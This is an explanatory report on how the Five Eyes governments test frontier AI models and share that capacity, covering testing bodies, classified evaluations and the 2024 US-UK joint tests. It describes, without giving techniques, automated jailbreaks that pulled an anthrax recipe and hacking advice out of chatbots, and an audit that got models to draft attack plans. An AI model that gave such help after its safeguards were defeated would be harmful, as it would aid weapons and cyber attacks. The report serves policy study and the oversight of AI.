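# The Five Eyes Alliance and the Sharing of AI Evaluation Capacity

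## What are the Five Eyes, and how do governments evaluate AI models?

The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance dates from the 1940s and focuses on signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of foreign communications. Since 2023, four of the five governments have set up bodies that test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, stop it from giving dangerous help.

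Intelligence work and AI evaluation cover some of the same subjects. Evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon, and intelligence agencies have long studied who attempts such things and how. The five states' long habit of sharing secrets is a reason to expect them to share their means of testing AI too. How much they can share depends on the alliance's rules and on who controls each thing a tester needs, since private companies own the models and civilian departments set up the testing bodies.

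### The alliance and its working rules

Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement in March 1946. They first called it BRUSA and later UKUSA, and extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the chronology in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is the American party to the agreement, and each of the other members has a counterpart agency. All five agencies have a branch or sister body that defends computer networks.

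| State | In the agreement since | Signals-intelligence agency | Cyber-security arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1946 | National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, alongside CISA, a civilian agency |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | 1948 | Communications Security Establishment | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
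| Australia | 1956 | Australian Signals Directorate | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| New Zealand | 1956 | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre |

Under the 1946 agreement, the two sides shared their work on foreign communications by default, from raw intercepts to finished translations, and had to ask for an exception to withhold anything. Neither side could deal with an outside state on the subject without the other's agreement. The sharing rule is unusually generous, but it covers only communications intelligence and creates no duty to share tests of commercial software.

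Anyone who reads secret material needs a security clearance, which their own government grants after a background check, and a reason to see the particular file. The allies generally accept one another's clearances. Each document carries a marking that shows which countries' cleared staff may read it. An American report marked "REL TO USA, FVEY" may go to all five members, while one marked NOFORN, short for "no foreign nationals", may go only to Americans. The alliance is named after an older marking of the same sort, which limited a paper to Australian, Canadian, New Zealand, British and American "eyes only".

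Under a further rule, originator control, whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it, even after it has been shared with another country. Suppose GCHQ gives its Canadian counterpart a report on a criminal group that uses chatbots to write malware. Canadian officials with the right clearance may read it, but they need GCHQ's agreement before giving it to France or to a university team that writes AI tests for the Canadian government. The rule protects the report's source. It also encourages sharing, because an agency that feared its intelligence would be passed on would share less.

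The agencies also post staff to one another. A liaison officer represents the home agency in the host's capital, while an integrated officer fills an ordinary job inside the host agency and works under its rules. These postings spread unwritten methods and give each side people who know whom to call.

The cyber-security agencies are the most open part of the alliance, since their job is to warn businesses and the public, and they already deal with frontier AI. In June 2026 the five states' agencies jointly urged organisations to prepare for the risks of frontier AI, which New Zealand's NCSC, part of the GCSB, announced in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*. That October, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) made a more direct link, with the two governments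 promising to improve their exchange of information on AI security, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". That wording covers reports but not access to models.

### How a government tests a model

At the end of its first year, the British testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The method that takes the fewest resources is the question-and-answer benchmark. Testers write questions in a field of concern, for instance about how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, and experts write a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain. A second language model marks the answers against the rubric, and the institute calibrates those marks against scores from human experts. A benchmark can cover a lot of material in a few days, but it doesn't closely resemble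 any real use of a chatbot, and the institute advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

In an agent task, the model has to do something rather than describe how to do it. The testers give the model tools, a procedure for prompting it step by step and a way to recover from errors, then run it in a sandbox, a computer system isolated from real machines. In a common format called "capture the flag", the testers hide a string of text in a target system and the model succeeds if it finds it, so a computer can score the attempt. The tasks can be long. By May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AISI was testing models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI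 could finish it much faster.

Tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to extract dangerous knowledge that the testers already suspect a model has. The newspaper's reporters watched four of the institute's staff ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. The staff then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking advice that its safeguards should have blocked. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses.

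In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Experts at the UK AISI either walk through the known steps of a particular crime and see how far the model helps with each, or start from a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and see what the model suggests. This gives deeper insight than a benchmark, but the labour is expensive, and the institute usually runs each scenario only once. Uplift studies cost even more. In these, one group of people attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with an AI model, and another group attempts it with existing tools such as a search engine. Only this kind of comparison shows whether a high benchmark score means that the model actually helps people do the task.

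All of this takes time, and in a pre-deployment test, which takes place before a model's public release, the company sets the deadline. The institute responded by dividing its testing into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If testers find something worrying, they spend another one to two weeks on manual work, including new attacks on the safeguards. A serious finding at that stage leads to several weeks of full red-teaming. The institute called these tiers its "ideal end state", so they describe the time good testing would need, which companies may not always have allowed. To save days, its staff write and approve each experiment's design and a draft of the report before they receive the model.

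Testing also requires computing power, a less visible need. A single agent run can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Testers repeat runs because a model does not behave the same way every time, and automated attacks on safeguards multiply the calls further. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, those servers do most of the computing and the government supplies the sandbox. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, testers don't need permission but have to obtain the processors themselves.

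Evaluators also ask for a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which developers call "helpful-only". A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, however much it knows. If somebody later finds a way round the refusals, or steals the model and retrains it, everyone who relied on that score will have been misled. For the same reason, the UK AISI wants to be able to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrow subject, to see what it can do. Ordinary customers never get access to a helpful-only version of a leading closed model, and a government can't build one from outside, however much skill or money it has.

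### What one state can hand to another

A government's capacity to evaluate AI has six parts: access to models, test material, knowledge of threats, staff, secure computing and the results of earlier tests. Some of these are much easier to share with other countries than others.

Model access is the part of evaluation capacity that a state is least able to share. The company decides who may use an unreleased model or a helpful-only version, and on what terms. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to The New York Times, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, so Britain's access did not extend to Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Even a company's consent may not be enough. In June 2026 New Zealand officials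 warned ministers, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), that the US government had taken steps to limit access to frontier models. Open-weight models are the exception, since any state can download them.

Test material is far easier to share. A state that writes its own questions and agent tasks can give them to whomever it likes, and the UK AISI has published Inspect, the software framework in which it writes its tests, for anyone to use. The questions need more care than the software, because a model can score well from memory if they leak into its training data. For that reason, the institute wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its prompts. Each ally that holds a copy of the questions adds another place from which they could leak. This is a reason to share them with only a few partners under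 agreed handling rules, which intelligence allies know how to do.

The alliance's arrangements are best suited to sharing knowledge about threats. Testers have to map the routes by which a model could lead to harm before they can say which capabilities matter. The institute notes that doing this in detail often requires highly sensitive information about those routes and the people who might take them. A government can share what its own agencies know without asking any company, but it must respect originator control when the knowledge came from another ally, and a separate body of American law protects nuclear-weapons secrets. Some of the best evidence on how criminals misuse chatbots is in the developers' own records, which a state has to ask the company for.

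Governments can second a chemist or a software engineer to an ally's institute without outside permission, but the institute may limit what the visitor works on. The UK AISI gives staff access on a need-to-know basis, keeps a named list for each group, and gives every major AI company and every pre-deployment exercise its own code name. A Canadian secondee could presumably help design tests immediately, but a place on the list for an unreleased model would depend on what the institute had promised the model's developer.

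Secure computing means systems that testers can use to protect dangerous outputs, unpublished test questions and sometimes a company's model from theft. One state can give another time on these systems, or share the plans and security standards for building them. The developer also has a say if the system will hold a closed model or a connection to one.

A government that has tested a publicly available model can normally tell an ally what it found. Findings about an unreleased model are harder to share because they describe a product that competitors have not seen and may contain a working method for defeating its safeguards. The institute handles such information under government rules for commercially sensitive material, with further measures of its own. Its *Early lessons* sets out who inside the institute may see which information, but gives no rule for passing results to another state.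 The New York Times reported that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The developer decides who else may see the results, much as an agency does with an intelligence report it has supplied. Unlike GCHQ and the NSA, however, Anthropic and OpenAI do not belong to the alliance and have no eighty-year history of reciprocal favours to consider.

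### The testing bodies of the five states

The British body is the oldest. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, trace it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees, some of them from British intelligence agencies, and £360 million in government funding. It still had no regulatory power, so it tested what companies agreed to show it.

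The United States announced its AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023, the same month as the United Kingdom, and placed it in the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). The American body has always been small, with a budget of about $10 million for 2026. Its director, Chris Fall, took the post in April 2026 and had resigned by July, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still used the 2025 name. By October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research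 and had staff who reported to the White House. These conditions are a practical problem for an ally that hopes to exchange results with the centre, whatever the state of the alliance.

Canada's government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, according to its announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute has kept its name, and its initials, CAISI, are the same as the American centre's, so the two are easily confused. It began with C$50 million over five years and has an unusual structure. A small office in the industry ministry handles policy and foreign partners, while the National Research Council and a research charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, organise most of the science, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for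 the minister's use in Parliament. Much of the institute's early work went into research grants on subjects such as misinformation and synthetic content, and it also did some joint testing with foreign institutes.

Australia's government announced its institute later, in November 2025, with plans to open it in 2026 within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, according to Information Age. In *AI Safety Forum*, a mid-2026 speech in Sydney, Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Australia's AI Safety Institute counts the Australian Signals Directorate among those partners, so one of the five signals-intelligence agencies openly and formally takes part in civilian AI testing. The institute also has memorandums of understanding with AI developers, which are written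 statements of intended cooperation that are not normally legally binding.

The evidence indicates that New Zealand had no such body as of September 2026, though its government has not said so explicitly. The Canadian briefing lists the ten founding members of the International Network, the group of government testing bodies that began work in November 2024, which include Kenya and Singapore but not New Zealand. In July 2026 Alistair Knott, a professor at Victoria University of Wellington, described the government's approach to AI oversight as "light touch" and called for a national AI office, in the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia’s ‘Office of AI’?*. In September his colleague Andrew Lensen urged the country to create an institute like Australia's, in comments collected in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026). *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears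 grow* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the same complaint from several academics, that New Zealand lacks institutions which other countries now have.

New Zealand's nearest candidate for an AI evaluator is the New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology, which ministers opened in Auckland on 21 August 2026. According to the New Zealand National Party's *New Zealand Institute for Advanced Technology launches in Auckland* (2026), the institute's task is to speed up the development and sale of technologies such as AI and quantum devices, which is close to the opposite of an evaluator's job. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported that the opposition Labour Party promised an AI office if it won that year's general election. The GCSB could be testing models in secret, as any intelligence agency could. New Zealand has belonged to the alliance for seventy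 years and signs its joint warnings about AI, but on the public record it has no civilian evaluator to which an ally could send a test. In June 2026, a briefing by its diplomats recommended going to a summit in Washington, partly to raise early access to frontier models with American officials and companies.

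## Which AI evaluations depend on classified knowledge?

Testers may need secret knowledge to write a realistic question, to recognise a correct answer, or to judge whether the answer would tell an adversary anything new. For nuclear weapons, testers without a security clearance can do little of this. In chemistry and biology, uncleared testers can usually write questions and mark answers using published research, and in cyber security, software often marks the answers. In every field, testers need intelligence about what hostile states and groups already know, so that they can compare it with the help a model gives. Allies can gain the most from each other's help on tests that draw on secrets, but the law makes some of these tests the hardest to share.

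### Nuclear weapons

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classes information about designing and making nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out without government help. Only people with a special clearance may see it. A physicist without that clearance can write test questions from textbooks but doesn't know which problems have held up weapons programmes. Marking a model's answers is even harder, because the answer key would be a secret document, and a cleared expert who told an outsider that an answer was right might give away a secret by confirming it.

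A company that wants to know what its model could reveal therefore has to take the model to people with clearances. In the United States, many of them work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, and the agency's staff spent a year red-teaming its Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic's account of the project mainly describes a classifier that came out of the work, which separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. It leaves out what the staff learned about the models' nuclear knowledge. The company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

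The NNSA could not hand over its secrets, so it wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic, which had to protect its users' conversations, turned the list into a classifier. It then used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

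In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed threat, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Such a rate would matter because most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear subjects have innocent reasons. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

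In October 2024, while the red-teaming was under way, the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum directing the NNSA to seek a standing capacity to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using restricted data and classified threat information. The agency was to write automated tests and keep them up to date, build an interface for human red-teamers, and work out the legal and technical means of moving companies' models into its facilities. It had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model, testing the model as received and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the NNSA's role as leading these tests for the whole US government.

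### Chemical and biological weapons

Scientists have published much of the knowledge that matters in chemistry and biology. In 2024, for example, the American institute tested a Claude model on LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biological research, as US AISI and UK AISI reported. The benchmark's creators had collected scores from PhD-level biologists, so the testers could compare the model with experts. Neither this testing nor an uplift study requires a security clearance.

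Outsiders lack knowledge of secret weapons programmes and of the people now trying to start one. Suppose a model explains two laboratory steps equally well, and a hostile group has mastered the first but repeatedly failed at the second. Both answers would get the same mark on an ordinary benchmark, although only the second would help the group. Intelligence analysts may know which step the group is stuck on.

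The 2024 memorandum gave the Department of Homeland Security the task of supplying this sort of threat information and helping to interpret classified results. It was more cautious here than on nuclear testing and asked for a roadmap before any full programme. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that others would not mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". The concern is reasonable, because an international treaty bans the development of biological weapons, and a secret government project exploring how AI could help make one might look from outside like a breach.

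### Cyber attacks

Cyber testing depends least on classified knowledge. Testers can build capture-the-flag exercises from ordinary software with publicly known flaws. The British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. Evaluators can apparently publish useful results quickly, even about a model withheld from the market because of its hacking skills.

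Some tests need an intelligence agency. An agency may know of undisclosed flaws in common software and can check whether a model finds them, but publishing the result could expose the flaws. It also knows more than a civilian institute about the networks of rival states. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones (cited in Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). A civilian institute could imitate such networks but would not know how accurate the imitation was.

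The same problem is worse for codebreaking, because only the agencies know which codes they can already break. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described a secret NSA effort to slow AI development amid alarm over encryption.

A test can also be classified without relying on classified knowledge. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking skills. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The threshold is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy can stop developers from training a model to pass the test, and can hide from adversaries where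 the government thinks serious danger begins. Both would be good reasons to classify a benchmark even if any skilled hacker could have written it. But outsiders can't check a classified benchmark. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark that decides their status (Breaking Defense, 2026).

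### What remains of the American testing orders

The 2024 memorandum divided the work between civilian and security agencies. US AISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, was to run voluntary tests on at least two frontier models before their release. Agencies that held classified information were to run classified tests in their own fields. A month later, US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to connect the agencies. Its first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its job as developing new tests and running joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

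On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced them. Together with the executive order of 2 June, it left the testing orders as follows.

| Subject | Order of October 2024 | Published orders of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The NSA to develop rapid classified tests within 120 days | A classified benchmark, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered |
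| Nuclear and radiological risks | The NNSA to seek a testing capability within 120 days and complete first evaluations within 180 | No specific order to test commercial models |
| Chemical and biological risks | A roadmap for classified tests within 210 days and an Energy Department pilot project within 270 | No specific order to test commercial models |
| Results | Agencies to send them to US AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules | No equivalent duty |

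The new memorandum does include some testing. It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, and called for a plan that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It also called for partnerships with companies that could include joint red-teaming. Most of this concerns whether AI is reliable enough for American soldiers and spies to use, not whether a commercial model would help somebody build a weapon. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more. The NNSA can presumably keep testing under its ordinary powers, but no published presidential order now requires it to.

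A federal ban could also disrupt the agency's work with Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The review's effect on nuclear evaluations is not publicly known. The NSA obtained exceptions for its own use of Anthropic's models, and the June memorandum lets agencies keep otherwise forbidden contracts for up to a year for purposes that include "test and evaluation arrangements".

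TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. That month US CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, that developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards, and that staff from across government could take part through TRAINS. The task force's founding announcement cited the 2024 memorandum as its basis. Rescinding the memorandum did not in itself abolish TRAINS, but it removed the order for other agencies to send their results to the centre.

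The centre was also losing influence to the NSA. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The June order put the NSA's director in charge of designating covered models and gave Commerce a consulting role. It also provided for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

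It is hard to establish how far this new system works. Officials had finished a framework for it by August, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Late that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not name any company that had provided an unreleased one. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational. The White House had also told developers that the system would exclude open-weight models, which are the easiest for allies to test themselves.

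The executive order does not mention allies. The 2024 memorandum called for the defence and intelligence agencies to review "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners". Its replacement calls more narrowly for a strategy to share findings about threatening foreign AI. Under the published orders, an American ally might receive an assessment of a Chinese model, but the orders set out no way for it to obtain the NSA's benchmark for American models.

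### The British security agencies

Britain has published no comparable set of orders and relies more on staff with national security experience. The UK AISI is part of a civilian department, but its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. The New York Times reported that its staff included weapons inspectors and codebreakers, and that it works with national security agencies to identify and prepare for new threats. Former officials know what to ask and whom to contact, and they may still hold clearances, but having worked at GCHQ does not by itself give them access to its current files.

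The civilian institute can also help GCHQ get access to models. In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the UK AISI. The access came through the institute because it was the one with a relationship with the developer.

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre knows about real attacks on British networks, so it is an obvious source of advice on realistic hacking tests. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and its site at Porton Down specialises in defence against chemical and biological weapons. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI and would build on the cyber centre's expertise. The announcement establishes that both are partners, but not that either one writes the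 institute's test questions, marks the answers or runs classified tests of its own.

### Legal routes for sharing secret test material

The Five Eyes agreements help the allies share only some of this knowledge. Intelligence about foreign hackers often comes from intercepted communications, which the allies share by default. A tester in Ottawa or Canberra could therefore learn from an American report how a hostile group works, if the report's markings and originator control allow it. The duty to share intercepts does not cover the NSA's benchmark, which the agency built to test software, so Washington would have to decide to release it. Secret research on chemical and biological defence could also be shared only if the government that owns it decided to release it.

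Separate laws govern the sharing of nuclear weapons data. The United States may give weapon-design information to Britain under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, a treaty between those two countries alone. American law allows such exchanges only with allies that have already made substantial progress in developing their own nuclear weapons, and Britain is the only other Five Eyes member that has. The treaty also forbids Britain to pass the information to a third country unless the United States authorises the transfer and could lawfully have given that country the information directly.

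Even with Britain, the treaty allows sharing but doesn't make it automatic. It was written for defence purposes, and the two governments would have to bring tests of a commercial chatbot under those purposes. The obvious British recipient would be the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds the country's warheads. The UK AISI would need secure computers and staff with the right clearances before it could use the material itself. Neither government has publicly said that it uses the treaty for AI testing.

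Five Eyes membership does not give Canada, Australia and New Zealand access to American test questions on nuclear weapon design. Canada and Australia signed narrower nuclear agreements with the United States in the 1950s, on matters such as defence planning, but these do not give them access to weapon-design information. New Zealand, which banned nuclear weapons from its territory in 1987, is the least likely of the three to receive any such material. A Canadian on secondment to London might work on a hacking test marked for release to all five members but could not see nuclear questions that contained American design data.

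Australia, Canada and New Zealand could still benefit from tests of AI models for nuclear risks without seeing the secrets behind them. The NNSA was able to share its list of warning signs with a private company, without a treaty, because it had written the list at a classification level the company could receive. It could do the same for an ally, or simply tell the ally that a particular model needs stronger safeguards, in which case the ally would have to trust a conclusion it couldn't check. The three countries probably can't expect more than this because they have no nuclear weapons programmes.

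### Evaluations that need no secrets

Much government testing does not depend on classified knowledge. In agentic coding tests, a model writes or repairs software and a computer checks whether the result works. Most safeguard tests are nearly as simple, since testers can ask for something plainly dangerous and see whether the model refuses. In November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). An audit office could show that the safeguards had failed, but judging how well such plans would work in practice takes more specialised knowledge.

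Some evaluation questions are private but not classified. In July 2026, NIST introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A government can share unclassified private questions with an ally under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, without clearances or a treaty.

The American and British institutes' 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a rough estimate of how much testing depends on classified knowledge. Each institute ran its own tests in biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, making eight sets in total. All four American sets used public benchmarks. Britain withheld its biology results but published its other three sets. These included some privately written hacking tasks, which may have drawn on secret knowledge, although capture-the-flag exercises don't require it. So at least four of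 the seven published sets needed no classified knowledge, and probably none did. Allowing for some hidden input from security agencies, perhaps 80 to 90% of published government testing could be done by competent people without clearances.

The share for all government testing must be lower, because governments are less likely to publish tests that depend on secrets, but the public record is too thin to show how much lower. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but the institute keeps much of its research private. US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of the Republican senator Ted Budd, cites two that were published, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd was responding to reports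 in June that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and he asked that it be allowed to continue where possible. In November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so allies may now have to ask for the kind of results they could once read on its website, even those that never depended on a secret.

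## What did the US and UK test together in 2024?

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two frontier models before their release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published a long report on each. Both models and their scores are now long out of date, but the reports record in unusual detail the software, attack methods and advice that the two alliance members shared while testing the unreleased models.

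### The memorandum of April 2024

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the two institutes' plans. They would develop a shared approach to evaluation, covering methods, infrastructure and processes, and carry out at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They would also work together on technical research, explore staff exchanges and share information across all their activities. Donelan gave MPs the same list a fortnight later and added that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

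Most of these promises were cautious. The joint exercise was to use a publicly accessible model, which either institute could have tested alone. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges" near the top, but further down said only that the institutes would explore them. Neither of the joint reports published later that year mentions any staff exchanges.

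The governments also agreed to share information only in accordance with national laws, regulations "and contracts". Contracts matter most for unreleased models, because the memorandum left in force any terms a developer had set on who could see the results. In its own announcement, as it appears in its list of posts, the UK AISI said the agreement would also let the two institutes "share model access", but the official summary does not include this commitment.

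The US and UK institutes did more joint testing than they had promised. In autumn 2024, they tested two models that had not yet been released, after two developers agreed to give both governments access.

### How the institutes ran the tests

The two institutes followed the same procedure. Staff ran trial versions of their tests on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back. They corrected the prompts and the software, ran the full tests and wrote up what they found. They had to repeat part of this process for o1 because the early version they received often made mistakes when using tools or formatting its answers.

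For agent tasks, both institutes built software around the same loop. At each step, the software sends the model the task and a record of everything it has done so far, carries out the action the model proposes, and adds the result to the record. This continues until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

The institutes scored many of these tasks by "Pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This suits hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and keep trying until one does. "Pass@1" is the average success rate of a single attempt, so it measures the model's reliability.

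US AISI used the public benchmarks LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for hacking, MLAgentBench for AI development and HarmBench for safeguards. UK AISI used both public and private tasks. Both institutes compared each new model with older ones, because a new model adds little risk if it can do no more than models already available. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

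The table below shows the main capability scores from the two reports, with standard errors in percentage points. Where a cell has no error, the institutes did not print one as a number.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cybench, Pass@1 | US AISI | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
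| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level, Pass@10 | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level, Pass@10 | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average attempt | US AISI | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning | UK AISI | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

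Two figures appear for o1 because the report gives 46% in its summary and 36% in its results. The results section counts 13 tasks at that level, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic saw the institutes' initial findings before it released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November.

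In biology, US AISI used 1,166 questions from five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets. Claude did clearly worse than human experts at planning DNA-cloning procedures, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched the experts at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts, but only when it could write and run its own Python code, so a test without tools would have understated what it could do. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings and gave no reason.

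To test hacking ability, US AISI used Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which come from four professional-level competitions. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, and the times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Claude solved 13 tasks, but none of the 16 that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI had 47 hacking tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 that it had commissioned or written privately. Its experts rated each task by the skill it required. Level 1 is a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and level 2 is an apprentice with one to three years' experience. The scale runs up to level 6, a well-resourced state. Most of the tasks were at levels 1 and 2 and none was above level 4, so they could show whether Claude might help a beginner, but not whether it would be useful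 to a foreign intelligence service.

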